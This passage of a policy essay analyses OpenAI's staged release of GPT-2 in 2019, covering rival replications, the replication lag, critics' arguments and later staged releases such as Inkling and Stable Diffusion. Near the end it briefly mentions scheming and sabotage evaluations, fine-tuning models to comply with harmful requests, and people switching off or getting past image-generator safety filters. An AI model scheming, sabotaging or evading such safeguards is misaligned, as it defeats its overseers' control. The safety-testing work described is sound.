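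In August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it did not name them or describe how good their copies were. There may have been more, because laboratories usually keep results private until they publish a paper. OpenAI often did not know whom to ask in an organisation about an unreleased model, and Solaiman and colleagues write that it was largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got.

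### A student in Munich

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5B copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never worked with this type of model. The project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and cost him €600 to €800. Google's research programme covered the expensive part by giving him about a week's free use of a cluster of its AI processors. He described the cluster as more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

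With OpenAI's help, Leahy then compared how well his model and the original predicted the words of three standard collections of text. The scores are perplexities, which measure a model's uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Test | Full GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
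| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

In *Addendum* (2019), Leahy judged his copy less dangerous as a text generator than even the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. He had enough computing power, but he had trained the model badly. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess several settings. He also used a different method of adjusting the weights because the usual one needed too much memory. Withholding the training code seems to have hindered him more than the price of computing did, although he believed he had found the problems and could easily fix them.

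On 13 June, after discussions with other researchers, Leahy announced that he would not publish the weights. He thought that even a poor copy could save someone much of the computing needed to train a good one, and that releasing it would undermine his message. But his code was already public, along with a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second version, so anyone with similar hardware could still have repeated his work and looked for the faults.

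### OpenGPT-2

On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their own copy of the full-size model within 11 days. Their post with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, mentions the 774M version that OpenAI released on 20 August, and OpenAI's report dates the post to August. People could download the copy's weights or generate text through a free online notebook.

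Neither student had worked on language models before. They started from the code for GROVER, the news-writing model, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They kept nearly all the settings that the GROVER team had found to work for a model of this size. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the students followed its method and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI had published the program that splits text into pieces for the model to read.

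The students valued the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000 and noted that slower methods would cost much less. In their own tests, their copy had "similar perplexities over most datasets" to the original. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, and they did not test whether readers believed the copy's stories or how it behaved after fine-tuning. Still, the result suggests that their copy matched the original much more closely than Leahy's did.

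Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce. They wrote that if two beginners could reproduce it, many other people could too. They also hoped publishing their model would help defenders.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes that a malicious person with enough skill and computing power could also have replicated GPT-2. This is true, but a spammer would have needed $50,000 or computing donated by Google, and spammers already had cheaper ways to produce text. The students probably did more to spread the capability by publishing their weights in August than by proving that others could train such a model, because nobody needed to train one once the weights were available.

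### Larger models from Nvidia and Salesforce

By 20 August the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of GPT-2's design with 8.3 billion parameters, 5.6 times as many as the original, according to Nvidia's *MegatronLM*. A model that big does not fit in the memory of one processor, so the researchers split the calculations within each layer across eight. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) report in *Megatron-LM* that they used 512 processors in all. At the speed they give, the full training run would take about nine days.

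The model predicted text better than GPT-2, but not by as much as its size might suggest. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, it was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-2. An intermediate Nvidia model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 61.7%, slightly below the smaller GPT-2.

Nvidia published its code for training and testing the models, but the trained model that Hugging Face explains how to download has only 345 million parameters. Nvidia's method was therefore useful mainly to other laboratories with hundreds of processors, such as Microsoft, which soon used it to train a model with 17 billion parameters.

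Salesforce, a business software company, released CTRL, a language model that users can steer with "control codes". A code at the start of the prompt sets the kind of text the model writes, such as a news story or a product review. GPT-2 usually needed fine-tuning before it would write reviews reliably, so CTRL may have been easier to misuse for fake reviews, whatever its general quality. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had a clear way to compare how easily people could misuse two models with different strengths. In November, OpenAI noted that larger models had come out since August, and CTRL was probably one of them.

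### Restraint by other developers

In its August post, OpenAI concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible", citing other developers that had also held models back. The GROVER team had withheld its largest model from the public. Hugging Face released a conversational program in May, explained its limitations, and kept the larger model private. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345M version of its text generator, noting that this size matched the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER.

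Leahy's change of mind is the best support for OpenAI's view. He had a finished model and a release date, but other people's arguments persuaded him to cancel. It is harder to know why the groups OpenAI left unnamed did not publish. Some of the systems OpenAI discussed with other organisations were proprietary, and a company may keep a model private to make money from it, so not publishing does not show whether a group agreed with OpenAI about the risks.

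AI21's comparison suggests another limit. If developers will publish any model no larger than those already public, each larger release raises the size they consider acceptable. OpenAI's own staged releases would then have weakened the restraint it hoped to encourage.

Coordination also has to include everyone who can build the model. Suppose six groups have a copy and each has a 90% chance of keeping it private, independently of the others. The chance that all six keep it private is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With 20 groups it is 12%. In 2019 most groups held back, but one publication was enough to make a model of that size available to everyone.

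The GROVER team kept its largest weights from the general public but published code that Gokaslan and Cohen used to build OpenGPT-2. Nvidia also trained on RealNews, the team's collection of news articles. Holding back weights does little to slow replication if the developer publishes most of what others need to make their own.

A shared procedure does not always lead developers to withhold a model. OpenAI was working with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association, on how developers should decide what to publish. Salesforce tried out a process based on that work and decided to release CTRL.

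### Why OpenAI kept to its schedule

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for at least 66 days after OpenGPT-2 appeared. In May it had listed "the likelihood and timing of future replication and publication by others" among the factors in its release decisions. By August that factor was a reason to release the full model soon, since people who wanted to misuse it had a substitute. OpenAI still kept to its original plan because it wanted to complete its test case.

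Waiting may still have offered some protection. OpenGPT-2 might have been worse than the original in ways that perplexity does not measure, and an official OpenAI release would probably attract more users and more software built around it. The extra weeks also gave Cornell time to run its October survey and OpenAI time to improve its detector. But neither project required withholding the weights, and OpenAI did not say it was waiting for either.

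The last stage could teach other developers how to draw up contracts, work with partners and monitor forums, but it could not show whether withholding a model prevents misuse, because a similar model was public for almost the whole stage. The schedule also stayed the same after this rival copy was published, even though its publication was one of the most important developments of the nine months. This weakens the claim that the timetable depended on evidence.

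The rival copy, OpenGPT-2, strengthened one part of OpenAI's evidence. From late August, anyone could take full control of a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. When OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, it no longer had to extrapolate entirely from the 774M version. How much this adds depends on how many people used OpenGPT-2 and whether OpenAI's monitoring would have noticed misuse of it.

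### How long withholding can protect anyone

The replication lag limits how much protection a developer can buy by waiting. Let w be the time for which it withholds a model, and r the replication lag, counted from the same day. Let b be the time that a particular person or group would need to build an equivalent privately. Withholding then delays that group by the shortest of the three:

delay = min(w, r, b)

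For someone who cannot train a model at all, b is infinite and only w and r matter. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for 264 days (w), and an equivalent became public after 187 to 198 days (r). Withholding the weights therefore kept the capability from such people for a little over six months, and the rest of the wait gave almost no further protection. In the last window, OpenAI waited 77 days, but an equivalent was public within the first 11.

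For a group that could train its own copy, the delay may have been much shorter. Leahy produced a flawed copy within 16 weeks of the announcement while studying for a degree. A state agency with experienced staff and its own processors might have needed only a few weeks, though nobody has published an example. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate GPT-2 without OpenAI's help, and expected staged release to affect mainly those with low or moderate skills and resources. Staging therefore offered the least protection against more capable groups, which OpenAI was also least able to monitor.

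A developer can shorten the replication lag by what it publishes. OpenAI announced that a larger model trained on more text would write much better, and its paper and smaller versions gave replicators a design to copy. Theft or a leak can also make the weights available early, as happened with Stable Diffusion shortly before its public release in 2022.

A replacement can be close enough to the original for one misuse but not for another, and the formula ignores this by treating replacements as either equivalent or not. Leahy's copy had the same number of parameters as GPT-2 but was of little use to a propagandist. CTRL had a different design and might have suited a seller of fake reviews better than GPT-2. The replication lag therefore has to be defined for a particular misuse, and it may differ from one misuse to another.

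### Open-weight models in 2026

Developers now have estimates of the lag that OpenAI had to guess at. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

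If these gaps persist, in four to seven months somebody will publish weights that match today's best closed model. A developer that withholds the weights of such a model can therefore delay public access to weights that capable by at most that long. If its model already trails the best closed ones, the maximum delay is shorter by the length of that lag. The table subtracts the lag from the four to seven months.

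| Developer's model trails the best closed model by | Months until open rivals match it, if they trail by four | If they trail by seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 | 7 |
| 2 months | 2 | 5 |
| 4 months | 0 | 3 |
| 7 months | 0 | 0 |

Withholding weights can delay misuse when a developer's model is far ahead of other open-weight models, because people who need the weights cannot get anything as good elsewhere. If open rivals are level with it, a three-month pause delays misuse very little, since a misuser can download a competitor's model the same day. The developer still loses users during the pause, which gives it a commercial reason not to wait.

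The calculation assumes that rivals keep releasing weights and improving at the same rate. It also relies on estimates for the best open-weight models, which may include the developer's own. A company that leads the others by two months can withhold its next model for about two months before they catch up, even if that model is no better than the published gap would predict. An average over many tests may also hide a wider gap on the task that worries the developer.

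OpenAI's last GPT-2 window of 77 days would fit into four months (about 122 days), but its whole schedule of 264 days would continue for almost five months after an equivalent model was public. The four-month limit also restricts what a developer can learn before withholding the weights stops offering protection. The simple model of onset lags used earlier gives a 90% chance that misuse with a median lag of about five weeks begins within 122 days, though someone would still have to notice it. For misuse with a median lag of eight months, the chance is only 30%, and a seven-month window would raise it to 46%.

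A developer whose model is only as capable as its rivals' can at least study how people misused those models when they had full control of them, before it publishes its own. No smaller version or hosted service can provide that evidence, but the developer has to find the misuse without logs and work out which model was used.

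## Whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold

Withholding the full GPT-2 kept it for a little over six months from people who could not train their own copy. The fifth premise holds that the harm avoided by such a delay outweighs its cost. Let p be the chance that people would do serious harm with the model during the delay if they had it, H the size of that harm, s the share of it that withholding prevents, and C the cost of making everyone else wait. Let V be whatever else the developer gains by waiting, such as practice for a riskier model. Withholding is worthwhile if:

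p × s × H + V > C

If p is 5%, withholding prevents half the harm, and V is zero, the harm would have to be more than 40 times as large as the loss from the delay for withholding to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured these quantities for GPT-2, but most of the argument in 2019 was about one or another of them.

A fair judgment of OpenAI's decision has to use a probability of harm, p, that OpenAI could have estimated in February 2019. A harmless outcome does not show that an estimate of 5% was too high, since at that probability no harm would occur 19 times in 20.

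### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI's announcement gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding GPT-2. Many accounts report that OpenAI called the model "too dangerous to release", but that phrase does not appear in the announcement. It resembles a headline in *Wired*, "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". A headline in the *Guardian* told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton cited both headlines in a post within days of the announcement, copied at Zeus News.

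OpenAI had some part in this coverage. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI emailed details to selected journalists who agreed to hold their stories until a set time, which is why so many appeared on 14 February. It also let reporters try the model, as Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) recounts. Embargoes are normal, but this one meant the public heard about the danger from reporters before most researchers could examine the model.

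The headlines left out OpenAI's doubts about its decision and its promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. Mitchell was impressed by GPT-2's "astoundingly humanlike text" but called the headline about danger overwrought. The claim was still circulating in April 2026, when a Hacker News user, surprisetalk (2026), reposted a 2019 *Slate* article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, and a commenter put the claim first in a list of the company's exaggerations.

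### The critics' case

Lipton thought GPT-2 was good work but "science-as-usual", and he expected any of tens of equally strong laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two. He had taken the risk of machine-written text seriously since 2015, when he trained a network to write product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer. But he objected that withholding one model achieves nothing when a whole field is working towards the same result.

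His forecast was too early. The GROVER team revealed its model in May, according to the timeline OpenAI published in August, but a public copy of the full GPT-2 took about six months to appear.

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia and taught at Caltech, told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks". In VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, she added that secrecy would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources, and would do little to stop malicious people from copying the model. Critics also argued that open publication matters even more for potentially harmful research, because other researchers can look for faults and work out countermeasures (Vincent, 2019, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*).

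Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, made the most detailed case for release in his article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but a fake photograph loses most of its power once people know how easy it is to make one. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew they could be altered, while Photoshop has done society little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang concluded that the best protection against GPT-2 was to make its abilities as widely known as possible.

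This argument is stronger for a reader deciding whether to believe a single story than for the high-volume misuses on OpenAI's list. An agency that knows some of its public comments may be fake still has to find out which ones, and a person who knows about spam still has to delete it. Readers in Cornell's surveys also accepted invented news because of features such as official quotations and a neutral tone, and general scepticism might not have changed that.

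Hugh Zhang also questioned how good the model was. OpenAI's featured sample was a story about English-speaking unicorns. GPT-2 described the animals as having one horn in its first sentence and four in the next, and it dated their discovery, which the prompt presents as news, to two centuries earlier. Zhang argued that a strange prompt hides such errors because they stand out less in a story that is already absurd. He first wrote that unselected samples were much worse than the published ones, but Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page. The corrected article describes the unselected samples as much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories. Zhang still thought that none of the samples OpenAI had shown was good enough for direct misuse.

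Some critics objected that nobody could check OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had not compared GPT-2 with BERT, Google's leading language model, on equal terms, and without the weights outsiders could neither make that comparison nor test the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but warned of the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

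François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the announcement a publicity stunt. Lipton thought both sides might be partly right, since OpenAI could have been sincerely worried and also in the habit of promoting immature work by stressing its dangers. Whether OpenAI was sincere has no bearing on whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

Not all the critics wanted OpenAI to publish the weights immediately. Hugh Zhang accepted that a short delay could stop a quick attacker from acting before the public had absorbed the news, provided OpenAI committed to a date. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, told Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing here", though it had explained itself badly. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on fast.ai's site, makes a case for release because that side had received little careful attention, but does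 not claim to settle the question.

### What OpenAI knew in February 2019

GPT-2 surprised people who knew the field. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former dialogue systems researcher who had interned at OpenAI recalls searching his own model's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. A little over two years later, he was shocked to read GPT-2's unicorn story. Someone who had watched that change could reasonably wonder what else the model could do.

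OpenAI found that about half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes made simple mistakes about the world, such as describing fires burning under water. A propagandist could throw away half the articles and still have plenty, but a spammer who wants to send thousands of messages without reading them would find that failure rate harder to tolerate.

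OpenAI knew least about fine-tuning, which it expected to improve the model's performance on particular tasks but had not tested thoroughly. It had demonstrated one possible misuse, with the review generator, and had done no experiments on impersonation, another misuse it warned of. Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later admitted in *Import AI 375*, a June 2024 issue of his newsletter, that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify each of its warnings about misuse.

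According to VentureBeat, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said in February 2019 that they were cautious because they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. This puts the burden of proof on release, with good reason, because a developer can reverse a decision to withhold weights but not a decision to publish them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to the critics, argued that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth and that fake media had never been so easy to make.

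But the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any model indefinitely, because no developer can be highly confident about how the public will use one. It supports a delay only if the developer uses the time to find out. In February 2019, OpenAI could have fine-tuned the full model internally for phishing or propaganda and published the results. A few months' pause for such work was reasonable given what OpenAI knew then. Its uncertainty in February is a weaker reason for the pause between August and November, by which time it had studied the full model for at least nine months and an equivalent was public.

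### What happened after the release

Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since November 2019. Five years after the announcement, Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The misuses OpenAI had thought imminent took longer to arrive and had so far been less significant than it expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had been one not on the list, producing low-grade text to make money online.

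Clark names no harmful operation that used GPT-2, and OpenAI names none in its 2022 account of the misuse it had encountered. The closest well-documented case is still Max Weiss's Medicaid experiment.

One reason may be that GPT-2 was awkward to use. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues judged that it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing template messages consistently without much human oversight. Programmers had already built and shared bots that connected it to Reddit and to Discord, a chat service, and malicious groups used such forums to organise. But the researchers expected that turning these tools into a working malicious application would take time, and they saw little immediate risk. They concluded that the threat from less skilled people was further off than OpenAI had first thought.

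Clark offers a related explanation. OpenAI had asked what an "evil OpenAI", with the same skill and money but bad intentions, would do with the model, but few such organisations exist, even among intelligence agencies. Large-scale misuse came when products such as ChatGPT made language models simple enough for anyone to use. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that somebody might eventually put a simple public interface on a text generator, as others had done for face-swapping and for attacks that overload websites, but they could not tell when.

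The lack of documented cases is stronger evidence against some harms than others. A firm selling fake reviews could have used GPT-2 for years without anyone identifying the model, and nobody has ruled this out. Machine-written propaganda on a scale large enough to disrupt public debate would have been much harder to overlook. A good deal of small fraud could therefore have gone undocumented, but there is no sign of the large-scale social harm that OpenAI's announcement had raised as a possibility.

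### What later models can show about GPT-2

Much of the evidence people cite about the dangers of GPT-2 concerns other models.

| Evidence | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss's comments, 2019 | GPT-2, 124M version | A student could supply most of the comments in a real consultation |
| Solaiman and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2, up to 774M | Talk of misuse, but no attacks seen |
| OpenAI, 2022 | GPT-3, hosted | Hundreds of people trying to misuse the model, often in unexpected ways |
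| Kilcher's GPT-4chan, 2022 | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | A fine-tuned model could flood a message board with abuse |
| Clark, 2024 | Mostly models far better than GPT-2 | The misuses OpenAI predicted arrived late |

GPT-3 was more capable than GPT-2 and easier to use, so if people found it useful for some kind of fraud, that does not show GPT-2 would have been good enough. If they found GPT-3 of little use, GPT-2 would probably have been even less useful. It is therefore easier to use evidence from later models to argue that GPT-2 was safe to release than to argue that it was dangerous.

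The reassurance is limited because OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3. It first gave access to a small private group, reviewed what customers planned to build, and capped how much they could generate. A propagandist might have avoided GPT-3 because of these controls and used GPT-2 instead. OpenAI wrote that its lessons applied mainly to developers who offer a model through an API.

OpenAI's 2022 account doesn't break down the hundreds of misuse cases, and OpenAI was still exploring whether to share statistics on them. Outsiders can't tell from the account how common political manipulation was, or how much harm these users did before OpenAI stopped them.

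The creator of WormGPT could have built on any downloadable model, including GPT-2, and said he had used the larger GPT-J. One criminal's choice is weak evidence of what criminals thought of GPT-2, but it fits Clark's view that the predicted misuses needed better models.

### Whether the delay prevented any harm

The nine months after the full release are the best guide to what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019, because the model was the same and the people who might misuse it had much the same skills. No serious harm from GPT-2 is on record for those months, so an immediate release would probably have done little harm.

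This comparison would be misleading if the delay itself made the later period safer. Detection research had improved by November, but OpenAI did not think its detector was accurate enough to rely on alone. The public may have become more sceptical of what it read online, though nobody measured this. More scepticism would have helped if Hugh Zhang was right that it limits the harm from deceptive technologies. In that case, the alarming headlines that he and other critics disliked may have done some good, since a routine paper would have reached far fewer people.

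Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more models like it, and names CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and GROVER. He thinks others built and released these models partly to correct OpenAI's break with the field's custom of publishing, or to prove OpenAI wrong. This is plausible for OpenGPT-2, whose makers wanted to show that beginners could copy the model, but less clear for GROVER, which its makers presented as a defence against fake news. More copies do not mean more harm, because if OpenAI had published the original in February, anyone who wanted to misuse it would not have needed a copy.

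Clark also came to doubt that anyone could have controlled the technology for long. He cites a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculates that the same training would have cost about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the cost of a model of that class at about $20. By Clark's figures, the cost fell 200-fold in five years. If it fell at a steady rate, it halved about every eight months, and so dropped by roughly half during the staged release.

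That is a strong argument against trying to withhold a model permanently, but a much weaker one against a nine-month delay. A spammer who could not afford $50,000 in February 2019 probably could not afford $23,000 in November.

### What the delay cost

Many people could build with GPT-2 without waiting for the full model. Solaiman and colleagues list applications that existed by November 2019. Deep TabNine, written by a former OpenAI intern, suggested code as programmers typed. Hugging Face had made an online editor that used the model to continue writers' text, and Grammarly had published research on using GPT-2 to correct grammar. Others had made games, chatbots, poetry and an experimental system for answering medical questions. Adam King's website Talk to Transformer let people try the released versions without installing anything.

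These developers missed any benefit the larger versions would have brought in the meantime. Cornell measured a small gain between the 774M version and the full model. If that was also true for honest uses, writers and programmers lost little during the last 77 days. They may have lost more between May and August, when the largest public version was the 355M one, because the 774M version was a clearer improvement over it.

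The staged release hindered researchers most when they needed the weights. Detection work could begin in May, when OpenAI published samples from all four versions. But anyone who wanted to fine-tune a full-size model or study its internals had to wait about six months for OpenGPT-2, become an OpenAI partner, or train a copy. Sam Bowman of New York University feared in February that the arrangement would slow research "without actually having a real long-term safety impact", according to Axios.

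Lawfare credits OpenAI for sharing the model with trusted partners, because closed publication otherwise favours large institutions over small ones. But only four organisations became partners, which left students without a laboratory's backing in the position Anandkumar had described.

Withholding GPT-2 led some groups to duplicate the work of training it. Gokaslan and colleagues trained OpenGPT-2 partly so that others could build on it and improve it. Training it took about $50,000 worth of computing. If five of the groups that replicated GPT-2 each used that much, the total would be about $250,000, though some would have trained such a model anyway to learn how.

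Hugh Zhang was more worried about the precedent. Researchers had made rapid progress partly because they could build on each other's published models, and he feared that others would follow OpenAI's example. Axios described the announcement as the first time a major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. If OpenAI's decision encouraged other developers to withhold models, it could have slowed research far more than the nine-month delay of one set of weights did. It could also have been beneficial if some of those models were dangerous.

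### Practising while the stakes are low

The delay's known drawbacks were modest, and it probably prevented little harm, so the case for it depends heavily on V. OpenAI made this argument from the start, writing in February 2019 that the field would eventually have to settle when to publish and when not to, and that GPT-2 might mark the "early beginnings" of such concerns. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, cited Facebook and Twitter as a warning because their designers had not considered that they might be changing public debate in a democracy.

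If GPT-2 was a rehearsal, its harmlessness is no objection to the staged release, because a developer should rehearse on a model with which mistakes do little harm. OpenAI got practice in drawing up contracts and deciding what to publish. But a harmless model is a poor test of monitoring, because when few people attempt misuse, the developer does not find out whether its monitoring would have caught them.

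Withholding a model as a rehearsal can also reduce trust. When a reader defended OpenAI, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion of misuse. The jokes about GPT-2 that still circulated in 2026 suggest that some people came to treat the episode as a reason to disbelieve later warnings. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by saying more plainly which dangers it had tested and which it had only imagined.

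OpenAI has since changed its account of GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it published in 2025, says the company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to practise for that moment was to treat existing systems, such as GPT-2, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expects gradual progress and prefers to learn from each system by deploying it. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version of the passage that calls the caution "disproportionate", so OpenAI seems to have softened the wording.

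Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. He denied that a belief in sudden leaps had motivated any part of the GPT-2 release. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, he argued that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, as the company now recommends, and that security experts had welcomed the caution. Brundage accepted that publishing everything at once would probably have turned out fine, but he did not think it would have been responsible given what OpenAI knew.

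The texts of 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI said nothing then about a sudden leap to general intelligence. In May 2019 it described a staged release close to the approach it presents in 2025 as the alternative to its caution over GPT-2. The 2025 account is right that OpenAI was also preparing for more powerful systems, as OpenAI said in February 2019, but it could prepare for them without believing they would arrive suddenly.

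thezvi warns against concluding that OpenAI looked silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake, if it was one. Clark's answer is that OpenAI foresaw many of the right misuses but misjudged when they would come and how much they would matter. He draws the lesson that strong claims need strong evidence, and thinks the study comparing synthetic news with real news helped because it tied one of OpenAI's fears to a measurement.

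## Which later releases were staged

Whether the staged release of GPT-2 was a one-off, as people often say, depends on what counts as a repeat. Here, a later release counts if access grows in steps, each pause serves to gather evidence, and the next step depends on that evidence. Several later releases meet the first condition and a few meet the second. The third is harder to judge because outsiders rarely see how a developer reached its decision. They can only check whether the developer said beforehand what would change its plan, and what it published afterwards.

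GPT-2's staged release is an imperfect standard, since OpenAI named no threshold for changing its plan and kept to its schedule after a rival copy appeared. A later release can count as a repeat without improving on either point.

Solaiman reviewed generative AI systems publicised between 2018 and 2022 but discussed only two as examples of staged release: GPT-2, staged by size, and Stable Diffusion, staged by access.

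### Model families with several sizes

OpenAI's CLIP is the most likely second case of staging by size. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a written description, so a user can sort photographs into any categories they can describe. The copy of OpenAI's *Model Card* on Hugging Face dates the model to January 2021. *CLIP Variants*, a collection of converted copies, includes five versions built on one type of image-reading network and four on another, so OpenAI made at least nine available. Judging by file size, the image-reading part of the largest version in the first group is 11 times as big as that of the smallest, a range similar to that of GPT-2's four versions.

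Neither document gives release dates for the individual versions of CLIP, so we can't tell whether OpenAI released the smallest first, as it did with GPT-2. Without the order of release, we can't tell whether CLIP meets even the first condition.

OpenAI published findings about CLIP's risks from a test in which the model sorted pictures of people into categories that included crime-related and non-human ones. The results differed significantly by race and gender, and these differences shifted when the researchers changed the categories. OpenAI concluded that anyone using CLIP for a particular task would have to test it on that task first. It restricted the model to research and ruled out surveillance and facial recognition regardless of how well CLIP performed.

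These tests required the model but not its public release, and the card does not link them to any decision to publish or withhold a larger version. OpenAI also could not enforce the research-only restriction once people had downloaded the weights, and Hugging Face counted 6.4 million downloads of one version in a single month.

Solaiman classes Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, as downloadable, but also notes that a developer can restrict who may download a model. If Meta published the smaller OPT models for everyone and gave the largest only to researchers who applied, it was sorting users by how far it trusted them. That arrangement could last indefinitely, and it would be a staged release only if Meta planned to give more people access after seeing what the first researchers did or found.

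The other family is Llama 2. If Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version until it finished testing, that was a delay. If Meta used evidence of how people used the published sizes to decide whether to release the 34B version, that was staging by size. A developer might never publish a version in either case, so its absence alone is not evidence of staging.

### Inkling, largest version first

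Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. At the time, it only previewed a lighter version, Inkling-Small, and said it would release those weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* confirms that both sets of weights are now public.

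Releasing the larger model first reverses the order of GPT-2's release. Once a larger model is public, a smaller one from the same family adds risk mainly if its size makes it more useful for misuse, for example because it runs on cheaper hardware. Thinking Machines considered whether easier access could make harmful abilities easier to use, so it had a reason to test Inkling-Small separately.

Its staff measured what both models knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about cyberattacks, and whether the models could use that knowledge. They also tried harmful requests in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Four outside organisations then examined Inkling before its release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and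 Scale AI looked for general misuse.

The third test was the most relevant to an open-weight release. Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The altered copies gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models gave. This is better evidence about the published weights than a smaller version or a filtered hosted service can supply, because the company tested the real model as a misuser would have it. The result still depends on how well the company did the fine-tuning and on whether the tests resemble what a misuser would attempt.

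Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Its post summarises the results without giving scores, so readers cannot tell whether Inkling was well below the strongest open models in these areas or about level with them.

Thinking Machines cites no evidence from public use of Inkling after 15 July. It delayed the release of Inkling-Small's weights for tests that it could have run without the earlier release. Access grew in steps and the company gathered evidence, but the first step does not seem to have supplied any of the evidence for the second, so this was not a properly staged release. The company does propose proper stages for more capable models in future.

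OpenAI's reported postponement of gpt-oss in 2025 belongs in the same category. A developer can learn a lot by fine-tuning its own model during a postponement, and Thinking Machines says it drew on OpenAI's framework for fine-tuning safety. But a postponement without an earlier public stage does not meet the first condition, however thorough the tests are.

### Stable Diffusion's hosted stage

Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which met the first condition. It also ran a beta test with outside users. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that this test included red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) for fake intimate images of real people. Stability AI published no red-teaming results for sexual content, although generating such content became one of the model's main misuses within months.

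The weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage, shortly before their official release in August 2022, so the leak probably made the stage only slightly shorter than Stability AI had planned. By the earlier formula for onset lags, about 70% of misuse with a median lag of one week would begin within 12 days, but only 24% of misuse with a median lag of a month would. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

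A longer stage might not have revealed much more about sexual imagery. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual content, which anyone who downloaded the model could easily switch off. Stability AI could have learned from users of a hosted version what people asked for and how often the filter failed, but not what people would make without the filter or with later add-ons such as DreamBooth.

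OpenAI had introduced its image generator, DALL·E 2, four months earlier and kept the weights private. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, commissioned independent red-teaming, blocked prompts that named celebrities, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the service as problems emerged. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL·E 2 to make intimate images of particular people.

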